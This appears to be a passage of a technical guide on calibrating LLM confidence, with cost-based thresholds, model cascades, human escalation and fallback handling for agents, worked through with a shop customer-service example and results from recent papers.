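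Stopping reasoning early also saves time. When the wrapper checked the option letters at intervals and stopped the reasoning once confidence in the answer was high enough, accuracy stayed at 81.6%, and the model wrote 72% as many reasoning tokens as when it always reasoned. Each checkpoint needed its own temperature correction because the model became more overconfident the longer it reasoned.

The share of escalated questions depends heavily on what people ask. On 231 questions from JevBench, a separate benchmark with many short business decisions, the same thresholds escalated only 29.4%. The cascade answered 224 correctly, compared with 226 when the model always reasoned and 200 for Jev.

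### Adding a person as the last stage

In the $720 policy, the wrapper sends each request to its destination once and treats the stronger model's answer as final. Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, let the wrapper consult a person after either model. They choose thresholds to minimise

risk = P(wrong answer accepted) + λc × average model cost + λa × P(sent to a person)

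where λc and λa set the price of computation and human review relative to an error. For the shop, dividing every cost by the $6 price of an error gives 0.05 for a call to the stronger model and 0.167 for an employee.

Once the shop has paid for the stronger model's answer, the $0.30 no longer affects the decision. The wrapper should accept the answer if its probability of being right is above 0.833, the same break-even threshold as before, and otherwise send it to an employee. Suppose the shop escalates the 100 requests at 0.65, where the stronger model is right 70 times. The model's confidence might be above the threshold for 60 answers, of which 57 are right, and below it for the other 40, of which 13 are right. Accepting the 60 and reviewing the 40 would cost $30 for the calls, $18 for errors and $40 for reviews. The total of $88 is less than the $100 for sending all the requests to an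 employee, and it would lower the cost of the whole policy from $720 to $708. This requires a separate calibration set for the stronger model, made up of requests that the wrapper would escalate.

Fanconi and van der Schaar also tried having the larger model check the small model's answer before writing one of its own. A check costs less than a full answer because the model writes only a yes or no, and writing a token usually costs several times as much as reading one. With Llama models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, this method gained more than twice as much accuracy per unit of extra cost on easy school science questions as moving requests to the large model without any selection. On harder science questions, it gained 38% more. Having the small model check itself showed no clear benefit on either set.

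On two sets of medical exam questions, no method of checking was clearly better than unselective escalation. The paper suggests that poor confidence estimates caused this on one of the sets. The models were small by current standards, but the result is discouraging for difficult cases, where a reliable check would be most useful.

### Choosing a model before any answer exists

A cascade always runs the first model, so escalating adds that model's cost and delay to the stronger model's. A router avoids this by choosing one model based on the request alone. It can send a difficult request straight to the stronger model, but it has no answer to inspect, so it can miss the weaker model's mistakes on requests that looked easy.

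The *ThinkJev* experiments compared a confidence-based cascade with three routers that choose before the model answers. A router that used only the words and phrases in the question chose worse than the cascade on all four models. One that used the model's internal state was worse on two models and about equal on the others. The third asked the model whether it could decide at a glance, and it was the only router to beat the cascade.

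*Cluster, Route, Escalate* (Moslem, Kacmajor and colleagues, 2026) combines routing with escalation. The system groups similar requests and sends each group to the model with the best balance of errors and cost. A separate estimator then scores the answer, and the system escalates to the strongest model if the score is low. On telecommunications questions and competition mathematics, it was about as accurate as the strongest model, at a lower cost per token. The best assignment of groups to models changed with the hardware, so a team should redo the assignment when its servers or prices change.

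## Estimating confidence during a task of many steps

So far, the assistant has given one answer per request. To settle the cracked-tablet case, an agent may have to find the order, check the purchase date, read the return policy, ask for a photograph, check the stock, book the replacement and email the customer. The wrapper can get a confidence score for each step with any of the methods above, but the shop cares whether the whole run succeeds.

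### From one step to the whole task

Suppose a task takes ten steps and the model estimates that each has a 0.98 probability of being right. If the steps are independent and a single mistake ruins the task, the estimated probability of success is 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82. Small errors in step confidence grow with the number of steps. If the true probability is 0.96 per step, the task succeeds only 66% of the time, so 2 points of overconfidence per step becomes 15 points for the whole task.

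The steps of a real task are not independent, because a misread order number can spoil everything that follows. If every step is right 98% of the time, the success rate of a ten-step task can be anywhere from 80% to 98%. It is 98% if the mistakes all fall in the same 2% of runs, and 80% if each step fails in a different 2%.

Multiplying the accuracies of individual steps underestimates an agent's chance of avoiding mistakes, because mistakes tend to cluster. Lin and colleagues measured this on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with the open model Qwen3.5-9B. They counted a step as correct if it didn't take the agent further from its goal. Multiplying the average accuracies of the first 20 steps gave a 49.0% chance of completing them without a mistake, but 62.2% of runs did so.

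Overconfidence has the opposite effect, making the estimate too high. When Lin and colleagues gave a model chains of four unrelated questions and multiplied its stated confidences, ECE rose from 0.16–0.20 per question to 0.36–0.53 for the chain. A developer who multiplies step confidences therefore can't tell in advance whether the result will be too high or too low.

There is an exact version of the product:

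P(no mistakes in T steps) = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T

Here q₂ is the probability that step 2 is right given that step 1 was, q₃ is the probability that step 3 is right given that steps 1 and 2 were, and so on. This doesn't assume that the steps are independent, but the later values are hard to estimate because few runs get that far without a mistake.

The product also does not account for repairs. An agent that opens the wrong order can close it and open the right one. On ALFWorld, the agents recovered in about 60% of the runs that contained a mistake, yet no more than 10% of those runs succeeded, because the repairs used up too much of the 50-step limit. The first mistake came about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth of the way through for Llama-3.1-8B. Both models stated an average confidence of about 0.85 in the mistaken step.

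### Calibration for a step and for a run

Step-level calibration means that 90% of the steps given a confidence of 0.9 are right. Trajectory-level calibration means that when an agent puts its chance of eventual success at 0.9, 90% of those runs, or trajectories, succeed. Lin and colleagues require this to hold separately at each step number, because calibration errors early and late in a run can cancel out.

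They found such cancellation on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles. Qwen2.5-32B's estimate of its chance of success was 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. Fitting one isotonic regression to all the steps together reduced the calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. All four combinations of model and task they tested became overconfident late in the run, including Gemini 3.1 Pro on HotpotQA.

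Successful runs tend to finish early, so the runs still going near the step limit are mostly failures. The step number alone can therefore be a good predictor of whether a run will succeed. On ALFWorld it had an AUROC of 0.755 for Qwen and 0.768 for Llama, while the agents' stated chances of success scored 0.533 and 0.293. Llama's score is below 0.5 because it was usually more confident in the runs that failed than in those that succeeded. Stated confidence did better than the step number for Gemini on HotpotQA, so developers should compare the two on their own tasks.

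*Last Step Matters* (2026) also found that confidence predicts failure poorly until a run is nearly over. Halfway through, the agents' mean confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.46 at that point and still 0.34 at the end. Two other ways of asking for confidence gave the same pattern.

### The last, average or lowest confidence

A wrapper can also summarise the step confidences without multiplying them. Suppose the assistant states 0.95 for nine of its ten steps, including the last, and 0.60 for reading the photograph. The last confidence is 0.95, the average is 0.915 and the lowest is 0.60. (The product would be 0.38.)

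*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) compared these summaries on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online store. The table shows the results for an ordinary agent that doesn't check its own work.

| Summary of step confidences | AUROC, ALFWorld | ECE, ALFWorld | AUROC, WebShop | ECE, WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.913 | 0.306 | 0.863 | 0.335 |
| Average | 0.783 | 0.286 | 0.758 | 0.342 |
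| Lowest | 0.667 | 0.255 | 0.608 | 0.329 |

The last confidence is by far the best at separating successful runs from failed ones, probably because the agent has seen the results of its earlier actions. The lowest confidence is slightly better calibrated, since taking the minimum offsets some of the overconfidence. A developer with labelled runs should therefore start with the last confidence and correct its calibration, although it arrives too late to stop a run partway.

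### Reconsidering uncertain steps

Zhang and colleagues also used confidence to change what the agent does. At each step, their agent states its confidence and the reason for any doubt, and keeps both in memory. If the confidence is below a threshold, the agent makes three new proposals that address the doubt. It then adds up the confidence for each proposed action and takes the action with the highest total.

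This raised the success rate from 63.6% to 74.3% on ALFWorld and from 29.3% to 42.9% on WebShop. An agent that only sampled several answers reached 69.5% and 37.1%, so extra sampling may account for more than half of the gain. A threshold of about 0.9 gave the best balance of success and cost. Reconsidering often raised confidence more in runs that later failed than in those that succeeded. A wrapper therefore shouldn't treat higher confidence after reconsidering as evidence that the step is right.

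Intervening can also spoil runs that were going well. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) gives a condition for when it pays. Let p be the share of runs that would fail without intervention, r the share of those that intervention rescues, and d the share of the successful runs that it spoils. Intervening gains p × r and loses (1 − p) × d, so it helps only if

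p > d / (r + d)

On ALFWorld, reconsidering turned failure into success on 14.3% of the tasks and success into failure on 3.6%. (These figures match the 10.7-point gain only as shares of all tasks, although Zhang and colleagues describe them as shares of the failures and of the successes.) The share of failures rescued, r, is therefore about 0.39, and the share of successes lost, d, is about 0.06. At those rates, reconsidering helps if more than about 13% of runs would otherwise fail, and the ordinary agent failed on 36%. With the same r and d, reconsidering would have lowered the success rate of an agent that already succeeded 95% of the time.

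### Learning from the whole run

The last, average and lowest confidence each discard most of what happened during the run. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, use more of it in a method they call Holistic Trajectory Calibration. It starts from the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote and calculates 48 features of the run. These include how confidence changed from step to step, how much it varied within a step, its values at the start and end, and the number of steps. A logistic model then converts the features into a probability of success:

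confidence = σ(w₁x₁ + … + w₄₈x₄₈ + b)

This resembles Platt scaling with 48 inputs instead of one. The weights come from past runs labelled as successes or failures. In the tests, a few hundred runs were enough. The version in the table drops features that add little. SimpleQA contains factual questions, and GPQA contains harder science questions.

| Confidence score | ECE, SimpleQA | AUROC, SimpleQA | ECE, GPQA | AUROC, GPQA |
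|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.121 | 0.655 | 0.454 | 0.593 |
| Token probabilities, last step | 0.101 | 0.699 | 0.424 | 0.614 |
| The same, after temperature scaling | 0.071 | 0.698 | 0.139 | 0.610 |
| Holistic Trajectory Calibration | 0.068 | 0.752 | 0.102 | 0.706 |

Temperature scaling, which has a single parameter, gave most of the improvement in calibration. The extra features mainly improved the ranking. The most useful single feature usually came from the first or last step.

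The fitted weights didn't always transfer to other tasks. Weights learned on SimpleQA worked well on HotpotQA, but on GPQA they had an ECE of 0.304, compared with 0.102 for weights learned on GPQA itself. Weights learned on seven datasets together transferred better. On GAIA, a set of tool-using tasks left out of that training, their ECE was 0.118, compared with 0.142 for weights learned on GAIA and 0.382 for the last step's token probabilities. The weights learned on GAIA ranked runs better, though, with an AUROC of 0.686 against 0.647. A team could start with the general weights, but should replace them once it has enough labelled runs of its own.

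### Training an agent to predict its own success

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to state, at every step, the probability that the run would succeed. The reward for each step included the squared penalty described earlier, computed from the stated probability and the run's final outcome, which may be dozens of steps away.

On ALFWorld, four versions of the training cut ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of that improvement came from learning that most runs fail. Mean confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16, and only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful runs. (About 20% of runs succeeded, but failed runs have more steps.)

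Ranking is harder to interpret, because a confidence score can seem to predict success when it only reflects how easy the task is or how long the run has lasted. Hathidara controlled for difficulty by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task, and for run length by comparing steps with the same number. Over whole runs, the step number alone predicted success at least as well as any trained version did. In the first three steps, where the step number does not help, training raised AUROC from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. The agent had become better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but training made no detectable difference to how well it distinguished successful from failed attempts at the same task, and no version met the criterion Hathidara had set in advance.

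Results on TextWorld, a set of text-based games, showed some sign of the second ability. Within-task AUROC rose by 0.07 over the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over the full run. The ALFWorld result is still useful for deciding which tasks to give an agent. After training, the tenth of early steps with the highest confidence led to success 56% to 66% of the time, up from 49%.

### When escalating a step makes it worse

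A wrapper can also send only the uncertain steps to a stronger model. Han, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *NIOCIS*, tested this on logs from a group of agents doing computer-security work. At each of 3,875 points in the logs, a small model predicted which tool the agents had called next, from about 40 options on average. When its confidence was below a threshold, MIMO Pro V2.6, a general reasoning model, made the prediction instead.

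| Policy | Steps escalated | Agreement with the logged choice |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 0% | 30.7% |
| Cascade, threshold 0.55 | 74.1% | 20.9% |
| Cascade, threshold 0.75 | 80.2% | 19.1% |
| Cascade, threshold 0.90 | 85.0% | 16.5% |
| Reasoning model alone | 100% | 9.6% |

The cascade did worse than the small model at every threshold, and raising the threshold made it worse still. The small model's low confidence was justified, but the reasoning model matched the logs even less often on the same steps, so escalating did not satisfy the inequality from the previous section. Using the top-two margin or another confidence scale didn't help much, and the best alternative reached 22.6% at the same escalation rate of 74.1%.

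The comparison favoured the small model, which had trained on 12,613 decisions from the same logs, while the reasoning model had no such training. Another language model improved from 9.9% to 31.9% after training on the logs. Neither model in the comparison could see what the tools had returned, and the logged choices weren't necessarily the best ones. A developer should therefore test the stronger model on the steps it would receive in use, with the information it would have at those steps.

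### Where to place checks

Two runs with the same chance of failure can need different treatment. An assistant that has opened the wrong order can close it, but it can't take back an email sent to the wrong customer. The wrapper should therefore account for what intervening would change, as well as the risk of failure.

In the tablet case, the most important check comes just before the assistant books the replacement. The earlier steps only read information or ask questions, so mistakes there mostly waste time. The confidence threshold should reflect the consequences of the next action, and the check should cover both the action and the facts behind it. If the assistant has misread the order number, it may be rightly confident that the order it looked up qualifies for a replacement and still send one to the wrong person.

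The start of a run is a good time to decide whether the agent should attempt the request at all. Interrupting the agent soon after it begins work is risky. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents* found that when agents usually succeeded, most of the harm from intervening came in the first two steps, when the run was often already on course to succeed.

Waiting for a clear warning may leave the agent too few steps to recover. A limit on the number of steps can stop some hopeless runs sooner. The limit should depend on the type of task, since the easiest type on ALFWorld took 16 steps on average and the hardest took 46.

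If a run has changed nothing outside the system, the wrapper can check it at the end and try again if confidence is low. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents* recommends running the task more than once and choosing between the finished attempts when interruptions spoil a larger share of good runs than the share of bad runs they rescue. With either approach, the shop's assistant can prepare the booking and the email, but both must be held until the check is done, because a second attempt could otherwise send a second tablet.

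Saving the agent's state during a task lets it resume after a failure without starting again. *RippleCP* (2026) ran coding agents in matched pairs, saving the state in only one run of each pair, and made both runs fail at the same point. Having any saved state gave nearly all of the benefit, and where in the run it was saved mattered little. The shop could save the state at any convenient point before the booking.

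Before turning on automatic interventions, the developer should measure whether they help. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* suggests running 50 to 100 tasks with and without interventions to estimate the share of tasks that fail without them (p), the share of those failures that they fix (r), and the share of otherwise successful tasks that they cause to fail (d). It suggests turning interventions on only if p exceeds d / (r + d) by a safety margin.

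## Choosing what happens when confidence is too low

So far, the shop's wrapper has sent most uncertain requests to a stronger model or an employee, which is an expensive way to handle some simple problems. If a customer with two open orders writes "cancel it", a stronger model would also have to guess which order they mean, while the customer could answer that in one question. A fallback works when it supplies what the assistant was missing, so the wrapper needs some idea of why confidence was low.

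### Matching the fallback to the cause

| Cause of low confidence | Example from the shop | Fallback to try first |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's goal is unclear | "Cancel it", with two open orders | Ask the customer |
| A fact is missing | The prompt doesn't include the purchase date | Look it up |
| A stored plan may not fit | The return policy has changed since the plan was saved | Plan afresh |
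| No option fits | A question about opening hours, when the options are all about refunds | Decline, or pass it to general support |
| The request is hard | A partial refund on an order with two overlapping discounts | Call a stronger model, then an employee |

If none of these can finish in time, the assistant should default to an action that does little harm if it is wrong and that someone can still undo, such as leaving the order unchanged.

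A confidence of 0.60 could come from any row of the table. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) gives a test that separates unclear goals from missing facts. If different readings of the request would lead to different actions, the agent has to ask the user. If the right action would still be uncertain once the goal was clear, the agent should check the outside world, for example by searching a database. A wrapper could apply this test by having the model list the plausible readings and choose an action for each. If the action is the same for every reading, the agent doesn't need to ask the user which one they meant.

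A question also has to be worth the interruption. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) values a question by how much it should reduce uncertainty about the user's goal. If the customer means the newer order with probability 0.6 and the older one with probability 0.4, the entropy is 0.67 nats. Asking "which order?" should bring it to zero, while asking why they want to cancel might leave it unchanged.

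By default, models ask too few clarifying questions. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites a test that found this in ten models, especially late in a conversation, and another in which agents tended to invent missing details instead of asking for them. Inventing a detail, such as an order number, is more dangerous than stopping. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), models often recognised that a question was ambiguous when the prompt asked them to judge it, but rarely asked for clarification when the prompt only posed the question. Adding retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask, whether or not the question was ambiguous. The wrapper should therefore check for ambiguity in a separate call, before it adds search results to the prompt.

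Some requests need evidence from both documents and the user. *InfoGatherer* (2026) combines the two, and uses each follow-up question to ask for the most informative missing detail. In its medical example, the system asks about loss of smell because the answer would help confirm or rule out COVID.

### When none of the options fits

A "none of these" option helps only if the model chooses it at the right times. In *When the Right Answer Is Missing* (2026), Jev picked the right answer to arithmetic problems 99% of the time when it was listed. When it was missing, Jev chose the rejection option only 7% of the time and otherwise accepted a wrong number. Yet Jev was 99% accurate in those same cases when answering yes/no questions about whether candidate answers were correct. A second call to check the chosen amount could therefore catch errors in refund calculations. Using a tuned threshold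 for choosing the rejection option takes less compute than a second call. It raised correct rejections from 7% to 79%, and Jev still picked the right answer 97% of the time when it was listed.

A "none" threshold tuned on one task may not work on another. *Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* (2026) tuned the threshold on one set of texts and applied it to others. A threshold of 0.06, tuned for Jev on encyclopedia entries, rejected 69.3% of the texts in an emotion-labelling task even though the right label was on the list. The threshold tuned on the emotion task itself was 1.00, which rejects nothing.

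The same study separates requests that the system can't handle from those whose right option was left off the list. This distinction matters when software first picks a few candidates from a long list of actions. With 150 possible topics, a keyword search that kept only two candidates missed the right one for 31 of 300 requests. With ten candidates, it missed 5. If the model answers "none", the wrapper should therefore try a longer list before declining the request.

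A longer list also has a drawback, which depends on the model. When the list grew from two candidates to ten, Laya wrongly rejected 48.8% of the requests it could have handled, up from 15.2%. Jev's wrong rejections stayed near 3%, but it caught fewer of the requests that belonged to no topic (75%, down from 84%).

### Two thresholds and a middle band

With one threshold, the wrapper either acts or uses the fallback. A second, lower threshold creates a middle band in which the wrapper first runs a simple check, such as asking the customer to confirm the action. Requests below the band go straight to an employee.

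Suppose the check costs c and corrects a share s of the wrong actions without spoiling any right ones. A review costs r, a wrong action costs L, and p is the probability that the assistant is right. The check then costs c + (1 − s)(1 − p)L on average. Comparing this with the cost of acting, (1 − p)L, and with the cost of a review gives

upper threshold = 1 − c / (s × L)

lower threshold = 1 − (r − c) / ((1 − s) × L)

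If a confirmation message costs the shop $0.30 in delay and annoyance and catches half of the wrong actions, the thresholds are 0.90 for acting and 0.77 for asking for confirmation. The assistant acts on the 500 requests with a corrected confidence of 0.92, asks for confirmation on the 200 at 0.80, and sends the other 300 to employees. The total cost is $720, compared with $740 for the best single threshold.

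The band exists only if s is greater than c/r, so a check that costs 30% as much as a review has to catch more than 30% of the errors. If the message caught only 25% of them, the lower threshold would be above the upper one, and the shop should drop the message.

### When reviewers have limited time

The break-even rule assumes an employee is always free. Without the confirmation message, the rule sends 500 of the 1,000 requests to review. If employees have time for only 200, they should review the requests where a mistake is most likely: all 150 with a corrected confidence of 0.40 or 0.55, and 50 of the 150 at 0.70. Acting on a request at 0.70 costs $1.80 in expected errors, so a review slot is worth $1.80 instead of $1, and the break-even threshold falls from 0.833 to 0.70.

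When some mistakes cost more than others, the wrapper should rank requests by expected loss instead of confidence. A refund at 0.95 confidence with $50 at stake has an expected loss of $2.50, while a status update at 0.40 confidence with $2 at stake has an expected loss of $1.20. The refund should go to an employee first, even though its confidence is much higher.

A developer can also set a threshold according to the share of cases it would send to the fallback. *Improving Cascade Routing for Structured Attribute Generation with Heterogeneous Confidence* (Mansoori, Scarinci and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system in which a small model fills in product details, such as colour or voltage, and a larger model takes the uncertain cases. A single threshold would have sent the larger model 14.5% of the small model's answers to yes/no attributes but 48.3% of its answers to text attributes.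 The researchers instead gave each kind of attribute its own threshold, set so that about 20% of its past confidence scores fell below it. Compared with a single tuned threshold, this cut the share of all cases sent to the larger model from 26.4% to 19.3%, with almost the same precision. The same method works when the fallback is a team of people.

Thresholds set this way keep the workload steady only while requests stay similar. On a day with many hard requests, more will fall below the threshold than employees can handle. The shop needs a rule for the extra requests, such as holding them until the next morning.

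### When the fallback fails

The wrapper should give each fallback a time limit and a next step, because a stronger model can time out and a customer may never reply. The last step shouldn't depend on any outside service. If the stronger model times out, the request can go to the employees' queue. If the queue is closed, the assistant can leave the order unchanged and tell the customer when to expect a reply. If a customer doesn't reply to a confirmation message, the assistant shouldn't treat that as approval.

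*Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that the results alone would not have revealed. A Chinese logistics carrier used a fixed-rule program to recommend whether to approve appeals about liability for damaged parcels. When no rule gave a clear answer, the program recommended approval. The researchers tried sending these unclear cases to Claude Opus 4.6 instead. In the first run, a network setting made every call fail, and the code turned each failure into an approval. Accuracy hardly changed, because the program already recommended approval in these cases, so the fallback at first looked harmless.

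Once the calls worked, the fallback lowered accuracy on all three sets of cases. On the held-out set, accuracy fell from 77.3% to 74.4% and wrong rejections rose from 59 to 140, because the model rejected too readily. Employees still reviewed every case, which limited the harm. According to a note in the program's code, wrong rejections are safer than wrong approvals because employees can reopen a rejected case but can't reverse an approval. The failed calls therefore produced the riskier outcome. A wrapper should record failed calls as failures, never as decisions, and count them separately.

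The carrier couldn't solve the problem by sending only low-confidence cases to the model. On a separate set of 139 cases, the program marked 70% of its right answers as high confidence, but also 64% of its wrong ones. Its high-confidence answers were right 76% of the time and its other answers 70%, so the label was almost useless for choosing which cases needed help. A developer should compare these rates before building any fallback that depends on the score.

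### Whether code or the model should apply the rule

A developer can write the threshold in code, or describe the consequences in the prompt and let the model decide whether to act. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether models can make that decision. Their prompt offered one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining, and a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer. Answering breaks even at a confidence of λ / (1 + λ), so a model should answer only when its confidence is at least 0.50 for a penalty of 1, 0.91 for a penalty of 10, and 0.99 for a penalty of 100.

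The models answered nearly every question whatever the penalty, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Telling them to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

The researchers then applied the threshold themselves to the models' stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, this improved the scores of all ten models when the penalty was 10 or more. On a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-nano rose from −0.688 to −0.004 and Gemini 3 Flash from −0.517 to −0.169. However, all ten still scored below 0, the score a model would get by abstaining on every question. The models' expected calibration errors ranged from 0.47 to 0.85 on these very hard questions, so even the right rule accepted too many wrong answers. The confidence still needs to be corrected before code applies the rule.

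Models use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each, then repeated the questions with an added option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them. Its confidence in the first round predicted when it would abstain far better than the question's difficulty or subject did.

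To test whether low confidence caused the model to abstain, the researchers changed the confidence of Gemma 3 27B. They measured how the model's internal activity differed between high-confidence and low-confidence answers, then added or subtracted that difference while it answered new questions. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions when they lowered its confidence the most and on 7.0% when they raised it the most, compared with 28.2% when they left it unchanged. They attributed about two thirds of the effect to the change in confidence and about a quarter to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision. But its accuracy on the questions it answered only ranged from 59.2% to 53.7%, which suggests that its confidence was a weak guide to which answers were right.

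The models also followed explicit thresholds, but loosely. When the prompt told GPT-4o to abstain below a given confidence, it abstained more as that threshold rose. But when the instructed threshold was 46%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at 80% confidence. By the same fitted rule, an instructed threshold of 80% would produce an actual threshold of about 99%. The wording that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma, so the researchers tried 20 other versions.

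These results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues. Kumaran and colleagues either encouraged caution or stated the threshold, while Wang and colleagues gave the models a penalty and left them to work out the threshold from it. The models also differed, so the prompts may not explain all of the difference in results.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) studied a choice closer to the shop's. Eight models predicted human decisions, such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and then chose between implementing the prediction and escalating it to a person. The prompt included the accuracy of a simple rule for similar cases, which let the researchers estimate the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano. Llama 3.3 70B's estimated threshold was above 100%, because it escalated most cases even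 when the accuracy was high. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold, so replacing one model with another could greatly change how much work reaches employees.

The researchers then told two models that a wrong action was four times as bad as escalating, so the models should act only when their chance of being right is above 75%. The table shows how often each model made the right choice.

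| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Training Qwen on worked examples of the cost calculation raised this to almost 100%, even on a type of decision left out of the training. But the prompt contained the accuracy, so the model only had to read a percentage, multiply and compare. A line of code does this without training or arithmetic mistakes. Without the accuracy in the prompt, the trained model invented figures and made the right choice about 84% of the time.

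Breaking the decision into steps can also help. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) had eleven models list the facts needed to answer each question, rate their confidence in each fact, and answer only if the average was at least 0.90. The models still answered 87.6% of questions, and wrong answers fell from 13.1% of questions to 8.9%. But in about 69% of abstentions, the model would have answered correctly. At the shop's prices, reviewing 100 abstentions would cost $100 and avoid about 31 errors that would have cost $186. The method would lose money if a wrong action cost less than about three reviews.

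### When the right option becomes the fallback

In a typed decision model, the fallback is often one of the options, usually called "Other". Suppose the shop stops handling address changes automatically and moves them from their own option to "Other". The model still has to recognise an address change, but now it also needs the rule that address changes go to "Other".

*Lost in the Fallback* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Paired Fallback Robustness test, which measures whether a model chooses the fallback only when it is the right answer, however the fallback is worded. Each request has fifteen ordinary options and one fallback. For each text, one version of the request includes an option for the right category, and the other removes that option, which makes the fallback correct. Each version is tried with two equivalent descriptions of the fallback, one listing the categories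 it covers and one saying that it covers everything the other options don't. A model passes on a text only if it chooses correctly in all four combinations.

The researchers tested four open-weight models with about 4 billion parameters each, on three sets of texts. Pass rates ranged from 18.2% to 81.0%. Accuracy dropped most for Intern-Decision on TREC50, a set of questions sorted by the type of answer they need. On the 329 questions it had classified correctly in a separate test, it chose the right option 97.9% of the time when the question's category had its own option. When the fallback was the right option and its description excluded the other categories, accuracy fell to 23.1%.

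Even telling a model the category didn't always help. With the category in the prompt, JevK5 chose correctly on TREC50 every time an ordinary option was right. When the fallback was right, JevK5 chose it 71.1% of the time with the listed description and only 14.8% with the exclusion. Neither description was better for every model and task. On another dataset, moving the fallback from first to eleventh in the list reversed which description worked better for JevK5.

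Xie and colleagues also gave the models a cost rule for choosing between a fast answer and a slower, better one. The prompt supplied the expected quality of each answer, the extra cost of the slower one, and a weight for that cost. Each text was tested with two weights that called for different choices. No model chose correctly under both weights for any text, and two models always picked the fast answer. When the researchers did the calculation and put the results in the prompt, Kev and JevK5 chose correctly under both weights for every text, but SemIf still failed to do so for more than half.

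A safer approach is to have the model name the category and let code look up what to do with it. On TREC50, Intern-Decision handled 65.8% of texts correctly in both positions this way, compared with 21.0% with the exclusion wording. When the shop's policy changes, a developer edits one line in a table instead of relying on the model to follow a new description. The remaining errors come from misclassification, which still sent 22.8% of requests to the fallback unnecessarily. The model must also be able to take the full list of categories.

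Adjusting a threshold on the fallback's score is less effective. For Intern-Decision, it raised correct use of the fallback from 22.6% to 75.6% with the exclusion wording, but also raised unnecessary use from 1.4% to 20.6%. The model passed on 205 of the 500 texts with the best single threshold, and could have passed on 359 with a separate threshold for each text.

### Training a model to say "undecided"

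A developer with enough labelled data can train a model to recognise when there isn't enough information to decide. Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, trained a small model to answer yes, no or undecided, mostly on pairs of sentences where the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. A threshold can only act on low confidence, but this model can be highly confident that the evidence is insufficient. If the shop's policy requires a photograph and the customer hasn't sent one, "undecided" is the right answer even if the request is otherwise simple.

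On 44,597 test cases, the model was right 82.6% of the time, but it answered yes or no on 2,872 of the 14,064 undecided cases (20.4%). Its average confidence in the wrong yes answers was 0.74, so a confidence threshold of 0.70 would have accepted many of them.

Chandrasekaran also tried setting aside the 10% of cases with the lowest confidence, the highest entropy or the smallest top-two margin. All three raised the average F1 on the remaining cases by about the same amount, from 0.825 to 0.863. The experiment applied these thresholds to the model that had already learned the undecided label, so it doesn't show whether the label works better than a threshold alone. It does suggest using both. The label can cover cases that lack evidence, and a developer can adjust the threshold later without retraining.

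Confidence in an abstention may also need different treatment from confidence in an answer. Amazon's small model could give a value for a product attribute or abstain if no value was suitable. Mansoori and colleagues used the average log-probability of its output tokens to detect errors, with an AUROC of 0.743 for values and 0.715 for abstentions. That gap is modest, but 47% of the wrong abstentions scored in the same top range as 75% of the right ones, so a threshold would have missed many of the wrong ones. Since 88% of the abstentions were right, the researchers kept them all and sent only low-scoring values to a larger model.

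The small model's more common mistake was giving a value when it should have abstained. It abstained in only 31% of those cases. Sending low-scoring values to the larger model raised that share to 47%, but the larger model often abstained when there was a usable value, so the share of the system's abstentions that were correct fell from 88% to 65%.

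## Checking the wrapper after deployment

A threshold suits the requests and the model the developer tested, and both change after launch. The shop may start selling in Portugal, a new app may let customers dictate their messages, a colleague may reword the prompt, or the provider may replace the model. A new return policy can immediately make a stored plan wrong. Any of these changes can lower accuracy among the accepted answers without causing an error message.

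The escalation rate is easy to watch, but it depends only on confidence, so it can stay the same while accuracy falls. Suppose an improved assistant accepts 700 of every 1,000 requests and gets 95% of them right, which leaves 35 errors. When the return policy changes and the prompt doesn't, the assistant stays just as confident, so the wrapper still escalates 300 requests. If accuracy among the accepted answers falls to 90%, the errors double to 70.

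Even when confidence falls, it may fall less than accuracy. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026), moving from English to other languages lowered accuracy by 3.5 percentage points on average but confidence by only 1.8.

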